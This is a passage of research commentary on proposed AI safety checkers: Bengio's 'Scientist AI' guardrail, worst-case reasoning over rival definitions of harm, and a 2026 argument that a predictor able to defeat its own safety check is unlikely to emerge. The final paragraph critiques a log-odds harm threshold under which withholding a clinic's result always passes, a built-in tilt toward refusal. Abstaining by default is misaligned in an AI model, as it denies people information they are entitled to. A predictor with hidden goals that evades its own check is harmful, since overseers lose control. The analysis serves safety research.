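More data would not settle whether W or D is the right definition unless the data included people's verdicts about what is harmful. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one theory takes *H* to mean that harm occurred and another takes it to mean that someone recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative credence never changes. Without such verdicts, W and D also predict the same data, so both stay in the plausible set. Taking the worst case over them is then maximin with probabilities in place of harm scores.

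Later work keeps this structure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would check another system's actions against many plausible interpretations of a safety rule, and point to the safest option if some suggest harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training could produce such a predictor with little risk of hidden goals. Under assumptions about the training process, they prove that a predictor dangerous enough to defeat its own safety check is unlikely to emerge. The proof covers harms that would require many coordinated errors, but not honest mistakes or misuse. People would still have to decide which events count as harm.

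The 2026 design also reintroduces a baseline, because it compares answering with abstaining. It blocks an answer that would raise the log-odds of harm, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], by more than a set amount. Raising the probability of harm from 20% to 30% increases the log-odds by 0.54, and so does raising it from 1% to 1.7%, although the first increase adds about 14 times as many harmful outcomes. For the clinic's assistant, abstaining means withholding the result, so withholding adds nothing to the log-odds and always passes, even if the designers are certain that deception is the only harm.
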